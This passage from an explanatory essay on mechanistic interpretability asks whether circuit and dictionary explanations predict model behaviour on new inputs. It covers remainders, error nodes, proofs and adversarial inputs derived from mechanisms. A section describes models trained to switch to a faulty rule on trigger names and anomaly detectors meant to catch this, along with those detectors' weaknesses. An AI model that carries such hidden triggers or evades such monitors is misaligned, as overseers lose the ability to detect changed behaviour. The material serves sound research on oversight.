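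A larger dictionary has room for features that save less. In the example above, it would include the strong but rare concept once it could also fit every pattern that saves more than 0.000081 per token. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2024 that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. But Kantamneni and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features, and found that size made relatively little difference to their classifiers. Most of their 113 tasks concerned fairly ordinary subjects, such as news headlines and sport, so their result is weak evidence about rare concepts.

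Cho and colleagues propose training the dictionary on text the model generates freely when given only the marker that starts a text. They argue that text from other sources may contain things the model never learned to handle, which would fill the dictionary with features that don't reflect the model's own computation.

The evidence that dictionaries learn more stable features from a model's own text is mixed. For Pythia 2.8B, a base model, two dictionaries trained on the model's own text with different seeds shared 29% of their features, compared with 13–22% for dictionaries trained on three sets of instructions and answers. But web text worked at least as well. Across five other models, dictionaries trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, were always slightly more stable than those trained on the models' own writing.

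Cho and colleagues also counted "fake features", which are active on more than 10% of the tokens in random sequences. In five of seven models, these were less common when the features were learned from the model's own text. This is a useful check because a feature that is often active on nonsense is unlikely to stand for anything specific. However, a concept that appears once in a million tokens of the model's own text will be as hard to find as before, and the model may never produce a jailbreak by itself, since users write those.

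## What explanations leave out, and whether it matters on new inputs

Every explanation described so far leaves out part of the network's computation, called the unexplained remainder. Dictionaries reconstruct only part of a network's activations, and Nikankin and colleagues found no recognisable pattern in 9% of the neurons that matter for arithmetic. Researchers prefer explanations that leave a small remainder on the inputs they study, but the remainder may be larger on other inputs.

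Suppose a network gives each of two possible answers a score and picks the higher one. The margin is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, so the network is right whenever the margin is positive. A researcher who has found a circuit can divide the margin into two parts:

margin = circuit's contribution + remainder

| Prompts | Circuit | Remainder | Margin | Network's answer |
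|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | Right |
| New | 3.5 | −4.2 | −0.7 | Wrong |

On the studied prompts, the circuit supplies 3.5 of the 4.0 margin for the right answer, so it looks 87.5% faithful. It still supplies 3.5 on the new prompts, so anyone who knew the circuit would predict the right answer. That prediction fails because the rest of the network now contributes 4.2 towards the wrong answer, more than the circuit's 3.5.

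The forecast is correct only if the remainder stays above −3.5. A faithfulness of 87.5% doesn't guarantee that, even on the studied prompts, because the score is an average. An average remainder of 0.5 could mean 0.5 on every prompt, or 5 on half of them and −4 on the other half, in which case the network would get half of them wrong. New prompts can also activate parts of the network that were inactive on the studied prompts, like the second unit in the toy network, and the average doesn't include their effect.

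### What a dictionary fails to reconstruct

The remainder is easy to measure for a dictionary, since it is the activations minus their reconstruction. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this error in published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They tried to predict it from the activations x by multiplying them by a fixed matrix B, which splits the activations into three parts:

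x = x̂ + Bx + n

Here x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction, Bx is the part of the error that the matrix predicts, and n is the remaining error, called the nonlinear error.

The researchers fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000 from the same text collection. B predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. They report that a linear formula predicted the error's size even better, explaining over 90% of its variation, with a range of 70% to 95% across most dictionaries.

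Missing features would produce errors that can be predicted linearly from the activations. Suppose the activations are (6, 8) and the dictionary has no feature for the second direction. The reconstruction is (6, 0) and the error is (0, 8). On any input, the error is the second activation, which a matrix can copy. Engels and colleagues suspect that the linearly predictable part of the error contains the features a dictionary hasn't learned yet, because that part shrinks as dictionaries grow.

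The nonlinear part of the error seems to contain fewer missing features than the linear part. Its size was harder to predict from the activations. When Engels and colleagues trained a new dictionary on each part, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are fairly small. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes with the same number of active features per token gives better evidence. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed about the same as the dictionaries grew, although it fell somewhat in other layers. If the middle-layer trend continues, a larger dictionary won't remove the nonlinear error there.

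The nonlinear error also affects the network's predictions. Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction in turn and ran the rest of the network. Each part recovered lost prediction accuracy roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

The formula for predicting the error needs the activations, so it doesn't help someone who wants to forecast the network's behaviour without running it. The tests also used ordinary text of the kind used to fit B, so they don't show whether the formula would work on other kinds of input. A more useful finding for forecasting is that larger dictionaries mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a researcher can use a small dictionary to find passages where a large one will probably also do badly.

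### Whether the errors are worse than noise

Earlier in 2024, Wes Gurnee found that dictionary errors seemed unusually harmful. He replaced the activations of GPT-2 small with either a dictionary's reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's next-word probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did.

Engels and colleagues note that in two follow-up studies, this difference disappeared when the researchers moved the activations in the direction of the difference between two real activations instead of a random direction. This is likely because the network ignores most random changes, since its activations hardly vary in those directions, but responds to changes that resemble a switch to another input. Dictionary errors would then be about as harmful as real differences between inputs. That is still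 bad for an explanation, because it means the omitted part contains information the network uses.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines one possible reason why dictionaries leave things out. It considers features that need more than one direction, such as a position on a circle. In its experiments, a dictionary could keep reducing its training loss by dividing a circle into smaller and smaller arcs, with a feature for each. In a simulation with one very common feature of this kind, a dictionary with room for 100 million features found only 3 million different ones. If real dictionaries behave like this, a larger one would use most of its extra room to describe common features in finer detail, and rare features would stay in the unexplained remainder.

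Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this. When the points in their toy data also varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving early, so there was little reason to keep adding arcs.

A small remainder is also weak evidence that training has settled on a stable set of features. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a 2026 conference paper, compares dictionaries trained with different seeds on a small modular addition network. The reconstruction error stopped falling after about 20 passes through the data, but the dictionaries' features kept becoming more alike for more than 1,000 passes.

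### Replacement models and error nodes

Anthropic's researchers make the remainder visible by including it in the explanation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method behind the two-path account of 36 + 59. It has four steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the outputs of a model's feed-forward layers. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
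2. Put the transcoder in place of the feed-forward layers and leave the attention heads as they are. The result is a replacement model.
3. Choose a prompt and run the original model on it. Record what the transcoder gets wrong at each layer and token, and add these amounts to the replacement model as fixed corrections. Also fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation at their original values.
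4. Draw a graph of how the active features, the prompt's tokens and the corrections contribute to one another and to the output. The corrections appear as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model from step 2 on an 18-layer research model. With their largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts, excluding prompts that the original model got wrong or that were easy for it. The two models differ partly because an error in one layer changes the input to the next, so later features receive activations unlike those they were trained on.

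After step 3, the replacement model matches the original exactly, but only because the corrections make it match on that prompt. In the margin example, the circuit gives 3.5, and a correction of 0.5 brings it to the network's margin of 4.0. On the new prompts, the same correction would still give 4.0, but the network's margin is −0.7.

Estimates of how much of the computation the graphs capture depend on the measure. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score gives credit for partial explanations by measuring how much of the input to important nodes comes from something other than error nodes. One example graph from the largest transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Simplifying a graph lowers both scores. On a prompt about an acronym, completeness fell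 from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 nodes, the default setting, and 0.58 with 27.

In the accompanying study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, and a graph that seems satisfying could still be wrong. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations later replicated and extended the method in a joint report.

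Error nodes can make up most of an explanation on an unusual input. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They weren't surprised, since the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. But people most want to understand refusals on prompts like this one, and a forecaster relying on the features would have had almost nothing to reason from.

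### Omissions that error nodes don't show

The graphs also leave out how the model decides where to attend, because step 3 fixes the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where the right option is B. The graph traces the answer to a feature that is active on text following "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model recognised that 1945 was the right year. That happens in the attention patterns, and because the graph takes these as given, leaving out how they were computed doesn't count as an error. A graph can therefore have a high completeness score and still explain very little.

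Explanations can also fail because a feature is described wrongly. In the addition problems, the researchers thought a feature marked sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but they give different predictions for 37 + 58, where the sum ends in 5 and the numbers end in 7 and 8. The researchers found the mistake by checking the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They could not check a feature about refusals this exhaustively.

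Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing activations in both the original model and the replacement model and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues add that a transcoder with no error on its training data might still compute something different from the model and fail on other kinds of inputs.

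### Bounding the remainder with a proof

A circuit that always contributes 3.5 would guarantee a right answer on every possible input if someone could prove that the remainder never contributes less than −3. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn explanations into guarantees of this kind in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no feed-forward layers, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output.

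Running a network on every input proves its exact accuracy but takes the most computation, so Gross and colleagues wrote shorter proofs that use the mechanism. One of these needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. For example, the input (5, 9, 30, 12) has 30 as its largest number and 12 as its last. For networks of this design, if the network is right on every related input made only from 30, 12 and one of the other two numbers, such as (5, 5, 30, 12) and (9, 30, 9, 12), it must also be right on the original.

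A proof has to assume that the parts the mechanism doesn't explain take whatever values would hurt the network's performance most. Gross and colleagues describe this as an ablation of those parts. If a proof can't show that the network is right on an input under that assumption, it counts the network as wrong on that input.

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
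| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Shorter proof that uses more of the mechanism | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| Same, with a simpler way of adding worst cases | 34.9% | about 2 million |

Using some of the mechanism cut the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. After that, even small savings in computation greatly lowered the guaranteed accuracy. The networks were nearly always right, so the lower guarantees reflect possible errors that the proofs could not rule out.

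Much of the loss comes from adding up worst cases that can't happen together. Suppose one part of a network contributes −2 to the margin when the last number is even and 5 when it is odd, and another contributes 4 when the number is even and −3 when it is odd. The total is always 2, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets −2 − 3 = −5 and can't guarantee anything. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average effect of a shared variable from one part to the other before taking the worst cases, which raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

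The problem gets worse when unexplained parts of the network feed into one another. When they simplified several of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small random errors don't build up across layers. This is a serious difficulty for large networks, which have many layers and many small errors.

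They also found that proofs of equal length gave better guarantees for networks that their simplified description fitted more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way to evaluate any mechanistic explanation, since a more accurate one should allow a shorter proof or a better guarantee. Proofs are a stricter test than faithfulness scores, which depend on the prompts someone chose. But a proof needs a precise definition of the possible inputs and of a right answer. Both are easy to write down for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has either for ordinary conversation.

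Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what errors typically do instead of assuming the worst case. This would avoid much of the build-up of worst-case errors, but the estimates would be least reliable on unusual inputs, where the errors may not be typical.

### Flagging inputs where the explanation stops working

The best reply to the problem of the remainder is that a developer can run the network on each new input and check whether the explanation still accounts for the output, so nobody has to bound the remainder in advance. In the margin example, the remainder would jump from 0.5 to −4.2, and the developer could ignore the circuit's forecast and investigate. Paul Christiano proposed a version of this in 2022, called mechanistic anomaly detection. A detector learns what the network's internals look like during normal behaviour and flags inputs where they look different, without anyone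 having to know in advance what might go wrong.

In a test reported in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of texts and several other subjects.

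The detectors were trained only on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested on difficult questions with 12 new names of each type. A detector therefore had to ignore harmless changes, such as a harder question or an unfamiliar name, and still detect when the model switched to the faulty rule. This test imitates the developer's problem well, because nearly every new input differs from the old ones in some way.

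A typical detector measures how far the activations x on a new input are from their average μ on the trusted inputs:

distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here Σ records how much the activations normally vary in each direction, so a change counts for more in a direction that is usually steady. Other detectors estimated how much each attention head affected the answer, or counted active dictionary features that had never been active on the trusted inputs. Johnston and colleagues scored the detectors in the same way as the "living room" classifier, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the average scores across detectors and the best score of any detector:

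| Subject | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The best scores are optimistic, because a developer wouldn't know beforehand which detector to use. No detector worked for every subject on both models. The results were worse on Llama, the more capable model, but with only two models this may be chance. In some subjects Llama hardly learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect, but it did learn the rule for city populations and sentiment.

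The detectors may also respond to something other than the mechanism. An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, and detection was usually easier, apparently because the detectors had learned to recognise the name. Even in the harder version, they flagged Bob-like prompts about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. That is reasonable if the aim is to notice a change of mechanism, but the developer can't tell from a flag whether the answer is wrong.

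None of these detectors starts from a circuit and measures what the circuit leaves out. The one that counts new dictionary features comes closest. Across subjects and layers, its scores correlated at 0.99 with those of the simple distance measure, so describing the activations with features added almost nothing in this test. Detectors based on the effects of attention heads were worse overall, but they sometimes did a little better than chance where the others failed.

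Another approach looks for signs of error in a particular computation, rather than signs that it is unusual. VentureBeat's *Meta researchers open the LLM black box to repair flawed AI reasoning* describes a method that treats a reasoning error as a fault in a circuit's execution and examines the computation to find it.

Such detectors are harder to use when failures are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers an unwanted mechanism, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of normal inputs. Of 100,000 inputs, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 4,995, so a developer would have to examine about 57 flagged inputs to find each real one. Nearly all the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried outside arithmetic were worse than this. They think that simple detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better ones.

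## Building new inputs whose effect the mechanism predicts

Someone who trusts an explanation of a network can use it to write a new input that should make the network do something odd, then run the network to check whether it does. An anomaly detector can only react to an input once it arrives.

Predicting the effect of a newly built input is a demanding test of an explanation, because the researcher makes the prediction before running the model and can't adjust the explanation to fit the result. The input is usually one that nobody would have sampled, so a rule fitted to past behaviour gives little information about it. The prediction can easily fail, whereas a circuit rarely does badly on the prompts used to find it.

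This test uses an explanation to predict that the network will behave strangely on a new input, and the explanation passes if the network does. Searching for inputs on which a published circuit fails differs because it looks for cases where the circuit and the network disagree.

### Designing the test

The toy network y = x1 + 5·relu(x1 − x2 − 2) shows what a good test looks like. Suppose a researcher has read the weights of the second unit. Starting from the input (6, 6), the researcher plans to change x2 and writes down these predictions:

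| Input | Change in x2 | Predicted using the second unit | Predicted by y = x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | −2 | 6 | 6 |
| (6, 2) | −4 | 16 | 6 |
| (6, 0) | −6 | 26 | 6 |
| (6, 10) | +4 | 6 | 6 |

The input (6, 2) is the main test, and (6, 10) is its control. Both change x2 by four, but only (6, 2) should affect the output. If both did, the researcher would have learned only that large changes to x2 matter. The input (6, 0) tests the size of the effect, which is harder to predict correctly by luck than its direction.

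Nobody can predict a language model's output this exactly, but the same design works:

1. Before running the network, write down which output should change, in which direction and by roughly how much, and which step of the mechanism should cause it.
2. Check that a simpler rule doesn't predict the same thing. Most models do worse on long or messy prompts, so "accuracy will fall" is a weak prediction.
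3. Make control edits of the same length in the same place, chosen so that the mechanism predicts little effect.
4. Run the whole network, not only the circuit, and check that the internal step changed as well as the output.
5. Report every input built, including those that did nothing.

A single striking example is weak evidence if we don't know how many other inputs the researcher tried. Suppose a researcher builds 20 strange inputs, and each has a 10% chance of changing the answer for some reason unrelated to the explanation. The chance that at least one changes the answer is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

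### Patches and written labels in image models

The early examples come from older image models. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They collected one activation vector from each of a million images and placed similar vectors close together on a map. They divided the map into cells, generated a picture for each cell to show what its average activations represent, and estimated which categories each cell supports.

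They used these maps to compare pairs of similar categories. Among the cells that distinguish great white sharks from grey whales, one seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. If so, a baseball pasted onto a photograph of a grey whale should make the network more likely to answer "great white shark". A small baseball did change the top answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

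Another pair was "snorkel" and "scuba diver". One of the cells that favoured "scuba diver" showed something round and metallic, and supported the category "steam locomotive" even more strongly. The network was apparently using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. Adding a patch that resembled the cell's picture to a photograph of a snorkeller had much the same effect as the baseball.

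Pasting noodles onto a picture of a frying pan was less effective at making the network classify it as a wok. Carter and colleagues point out that the map's noodle cells differed less in their support for the two categories. They could have used this to predict the smaller effect, but they mention it only to explain the result.

Carter and colleagues then tried ten patches on 1,000 images each. A patch changed the answer to the intended category in about two in five images, or about half when they chose the best corner and size for each image. They compared each patch with a patch of random noise, in case any patch would work by covering the original object. This control is sensible, but the noise patch should be given the same choice of corners and sizes. They also report that some pairs of categories revealed no useful patches and some pictures on the maps had no effect, but they don't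 say how many.

Two years later, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described a similar weakness in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Some of CLIP's neurons respond to a concept whether it appears as an object or in writing. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *multimodal neurons*, gives the example of a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Writing dollar signs on a photograph of a dog should therefore make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, and it did.

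To measure how often this works, Goh and colleagues wrote a word at the same eight places on each of 1,000 photographs. They counted a success only if the model's top answer became the intended category, and left out photographs that the model had already put in that category.

| Written label | Intended category | How they found the label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | Reading neurons | 95.4% |
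| shark | Great white shark | Trying category names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | Reading neurons | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | Reading neurons | 36.4% |

The labels changed only about 7–8% of the pixels. There was no control with a meaningless label, but the prediction was specific, which partly makes up for this. Random damage to a photograph might easily produce a wrong answer, but it would rarely produce "piggy bank" out of 1,000 categories. The success rates varied a lot, and knowing that a neuron responds to both a word and an object was not enough to predict them.

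When the label changes CLIP's answer, the network may still have recognised the object. In later tests, CLIP made considerably fewer of these errors when the descriptions it chose from were better worded, so it probably represents both the apple and the note stuck to it. The neuron explains why the label has an effect, but the choice of categories also influences the answer.

More recent work has traced how the written word reaches the output. *Dyslexify*, a 2026 conference paper, locates attention heads in the second half of CLIP's layers that carry information about text. Removing them improved performance by up to 22% on images with misleading labels and reduced accuracy by less than 1% on ordinary ones. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) finds circuits for the same error in vision transformers and steers the model away from it. Both studies started from a known error, so they test the explanation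 by repairing the network rather than by predicting a new failure.

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, from 2025, also searches for misleading images like Carter and colleagues' patches. It finds that single neurons often respond to unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars, and uses these overlaps to generate many images containing things that CLIP wrongly associates with another category. Producing many examples automatically makes it easier to report a success rate instead of picking out the best cases.

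### A circuit that counts brackets

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested a prediction of this kind in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small language models trained on Python code. They forced most of each model's weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 non-zero in the sparsest models, so that each neuron would have few connections and its role would be easier to follow.

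One task was to close a list. In Python, a flat list such as [1, 2 needs one closing bracket, and a nested list such as [[1, 2 needs two. The circuit they found has three steps:

1. The model marks each token that is an opening bracket.
2. An attention head takes the average of these marks over all the tokens so far. Its result is a single number, which stands for the depth of nesting.
3. A second attention head compares this number with a threshold and supports two closing brackets if the number is high enough.

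Counting by averaging is a poor method, because the average also depends on how many other tokens there are. Suppose that the threshold is 0.07, and that a prompt has 20 tokens. A flat list with one opening bracket gives 1/20, or 0.05, and a nested one with two gives 0.10, so the circuit gets both right. These numbers are made up, but the same arithmetic predicts two kinds of error:

- If the nested list grows until the prompt has 40 tokens, the average falls to 2/40, or 0.05. The model should then close it with one bracket instead of two.
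- If a five-token comment containing two stray opening brackets comes before the flat list, the average rises to 3/25, or 0.12. The model should then close the flat list with two brackets.

Gao and colleagues found both errors. They used the complete model for the long lists, so the result does not depend on removing the rest of the network. They also checked the internal step and found that the errors followed the fall in the number that represents depth. This is the best-designed published case in one respect, because the mechanism predicts both the error and how the signal shrinks (in proportion to 1 divided by the number of tokens).

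They then tried long lists on ordinary dense models of similar ability, which also made the error, and they conclude that the error isn't peculiar to sparse models. This doesn't show that the dense models also take an average, because small models could fail on long lists for many reasons. For example, they might have trouble finding an opening bracket that is far back in the prompt.

Other inputs could distinguish these explanations. If the model averages over all the text so far, unrelated text before a nested list should cause about as many errors as extra items inside it. If the model has trouble finding a distant bracket, only text after the bracket should matter. The circuit also has no step that subtracts closing brackets, so a comment with balanced brackets should cause nearly as many errors as one with stray brackets. A model that correctly tracked nesting would ignore balanced brackets.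 A comment of equal length with no brackets would serve as the control.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they looked closely at three of 20 tasks, chosen because their circuits seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. For the bracket task, they removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others. The six channels in the simplified circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and it leaves out other parts that have another 1,217. They say they are "reasonably confident" in the explanation.

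Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading commercial model this way. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. In one test, they changed the part of the sparse model that records whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark, and transferred this change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. But this test intervened on activations, so it doesn't show that an explanation of the sparse model would predict the dense model's errors on new text.

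### Characters that disturb the count of line length

The other recent example is a study of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examined how the model breaks lines in text of a fixed width. This is harder than it looks, because the model receives tokens, not characters. If the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42, the word "tin" fits, because it brings the line to 46 with the space, but "aluminum" doesn't, because it brings the line to 51.

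They found that the model does roughly this:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters have passed since the last line break, which they use as a starting marker. The estimate is mostly the number of tokens multiplied by an average length of about four characters, with corrections for long and short tokens.
2. A similar process estimates the width of the earlier lines.
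3. Later heads compare the two to estimate how many characters are left.
4. The model compares that with the length of the word it is about to write, and starts a new line if the word won't fit.

They first tested this with ordinary interventions on the activations. Replacing the part that represents the character count with its average value for another count changed the model's decision about the line break. Then they looked for a way to produce the same effect by changing only the input text.

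The counting heads usually look back from one line break to the previous one. In records of changes to computer code, though, they looked back to "@@", which separates a header from the text that follows. Starting the count there makes sense in those records, but an "@@" placed in ordinary prose should make the model miscount.

Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the passage about aluminium without changing the length of the lines. The model had given a line break a probability of 0.79, and the insertion disrupted that prediction. As the explanation predicted, the heads attended to the inserted characters as well as to the previous line break.

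As controls, the researchers inserted 180 different two-character sequences in the same places, half of them a repeated character like "@@". Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the model's top prediction. A few had a large effect, and most of these looked like code or separators. Sequences that drew more of the heads' attention tended to reduce the probability of a line break more. These controls are the strongest part of the study, and better evidence than the original example, because they relate the size of the internal change to the size of the effect over many inputs.

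However, the researchers saw the attention patterns only after running the model on each sequence. They couldn't use the explanation to list the other disruptive sequences in advance, though someone could have guessed that separators used in code would be good candidates.

The model also showed the confusion when asked directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, whichever order the options came in. If the part after the inserted characters was longer than the other option, the model chose the other option as shorter, as expected if it counts from the insertion.

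A sharper test would predict how much the count changes. If the count restarted completely at "@@", placing "@@" 20 characters into the 42-character line would leave a count of about 22, and the model would act as though it had 28 characters left. Placing it two characters in would leave a count of about 40, and "aluminum" would only just fit. The disruption should grow as the insertion moves along the line. The heads still paid some attention to the real line break, so the model's actual count would probably fall between the restarted count and the full 42.

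Gurnee and colleagues list several things they didn't study, including how the model estimates the width when earlier lines differ, and how it handles words made of several tokens and uncertainty about the count. Someone with only this explanation couldn't predict what the model would do with a poem, where lines end for reasons other than width.

### What a successful prediction supports

A successful prediction is stronger evidence for an explanation when the result would be surprising if the explanation were wrong. It would be very surprising for a model to label a dog as a piggy bank without the finance neuron. Mistakes by a small model on long lists wouldn't be surprising, but a drop in accuracy that tracks a particular internal number as predicted is harder to explain another way.

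Even a surprising success supports only the part of the mechanism used to make the prediction. The stray-bracket test relied on the averaging step and hardly at all on the exact form of the threshold, and the "@@" test relied on where the count starts. Other steps could be wrong and both predictions would still succeed. The support is also strongest for inputs similar to the one tested. We can infer little about text in another language, or about a page of code where "@@" really is a separator, from a result on one passage with two extra characters.

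The mechanism a researcher builds an input from can depend on the method used to find it. *FlyHack* (2026) examines ten versions of a model of fly vision whose wiring follows a map of the connections in a real fly's brain. It ranks connections by their effect on the output under zero ablation, mean ablation and patching. When the model detected the direction of moving stripes, only about six of the 20 most important connections were the same under all three methods. An input built from one method's list might therefore work because of connections that another method's list leaves out.

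An explanation can predict errors on unusual inputs without explaining the errors a network ordinarily makes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should test circuits on inputs that the model gets wrong. A circuit that gives the right answer on these inputs may describe a useful part of the computation, but it leaves out whatever caused the model's error. For the bracket circuit, one could collect the lists that the model closes wrongly in real code and count how many are long or follow stray brackets. If most are neither, the averaging step would be a real weakness but would not explain most of these mistakes.

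Published cases are also a selected group. A team that builds a misleading input and finds that it does nothing usually doesn't publish that result. The studies here chose the behaviours as well as the inputs. Gao and colleagues picked simple circuits, and Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that a model does consistently well, because these are more likely to have clear mechanisms. That is good advice for making progress, but it means we can't use these successes to estimate how often an explanation of an arbitrary behaviour would pass the same test.

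### Whether a search without the internals would have found them

Goh and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison because they found their labels in two ways. They got "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by examining neurons. They found the other six by trying short category names and keeping the ones that worked, which requires no access to the internals. One of these, "shark", worked better than two of the three labels that came from neurons. According to the article's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read and suggested misleading text as a research subject.

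The neurons did help, because a search through category names could never have found "meow" or "$$$", neither of which is a category name. A person might still have thought of them without the neurons. The weakness is much easier to use than to discover, since anyone can write a word on a piece of paper and hold it in front of a camera.

The 180 control sequences in the line-breaking case amount to a small search of this kind, which found "@@" and several other disruptive sequences. A computer could try all 9,025 pairs of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, but somebody would first have to suspect that two stray characters might disturb a line break. The model's internals gave Gurnee and colleagues a reason to suspect this. Testers who routinely vary the length of a prompt would have found that the bracket model fails on long lists, but they would have been less likely to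 put stray brackets in a comment.

Automatic searches that use the weights without any explanation are often more effective. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that patches designed by optimisation work far more reliably than theirs, and that a more systematic way of finding patches would probably be better. *Pixels still beat text* compares handwritten labels with small changes to an image's pixels, found by repeatedly following the gradient towards a chosen answer. On a standard set of small images, these pixel changes generally altered CLIP's answer very easily. *FlyHack* includes a useful baseline for such searches, comparing its optimised stimuli with a plain pattern of stripes moving the opposite way.

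Pixel changes found by gradient search rarely occur by accident, though, and a list of them doesn't tell a developer which ordinary photographs to worry about. The finding about written words does, since it covers shop signs, packaging and slogans on clothes. The bracket circuit similarly suggests that any long list is a risk, and the averaging formula roughly indicates how long is too long. Such a description helps a forecaster more than a larger number of individual failures would, provided it is accurate across the inputs it covers.

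In a fair comparison, two teams would get the same model and the same number of runs, but only one team could examine the internals. Each team would write down the kinds of input on which it expected the model to fail, and a third group would then write new examples of each kind, along with controls of equal length. Counting each team's correct and wrong predictions would show whether examining the internals helped.

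## Forecasting right and wrong answers from internal causal variables

Huang and colleagues ran something close to this comparison in 2025. They compared methods that use only a model's outputs with methods that use its internals, on the same new inputs. They asked only whether the methods could tell, without checking the answer, if Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, had answered a prompt correctly.

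Huang and colleagues explain their reasoning on a conference poster. If a model can solve a task, it probably has a systematic way of doing so, which researchers can find by studying inputs it gets right. If the model then uses the same mechanism on an unfamiliar input, its answer is probably right too.

### Five tasks and ten shifts

For each of five tasks, earlier research had already proposed a causal model with one or two important variables:

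- **Prices.** The variables are the lower check and the upper check from the price task described earlier.
- **Names.** The model picks the right person in a sentence like the one about John and Mary. The variable is the position of the right name.
- **Cities.** The model names the country a city is in. The variable is the country.
- **Exam questions.** The model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The variable is the position of the chosen option.
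- **Harry Potter.** An instruction tells the model to pretend it doesn't know the books, and a user then quotes a passage and asks where it comes from. The variable is whether to refuse.

The researchers changed the inputs to each task in two ways, choosing changes that lowered the model's accuracy but left the task the same, such as typos, reworded questions and names in Chinese. The smallest drop was from 97% to 96%, for longer Harry Potter passages, and the largest was from 98% to 71%, for a reworded version of the names task.

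### Counterfactual simulation

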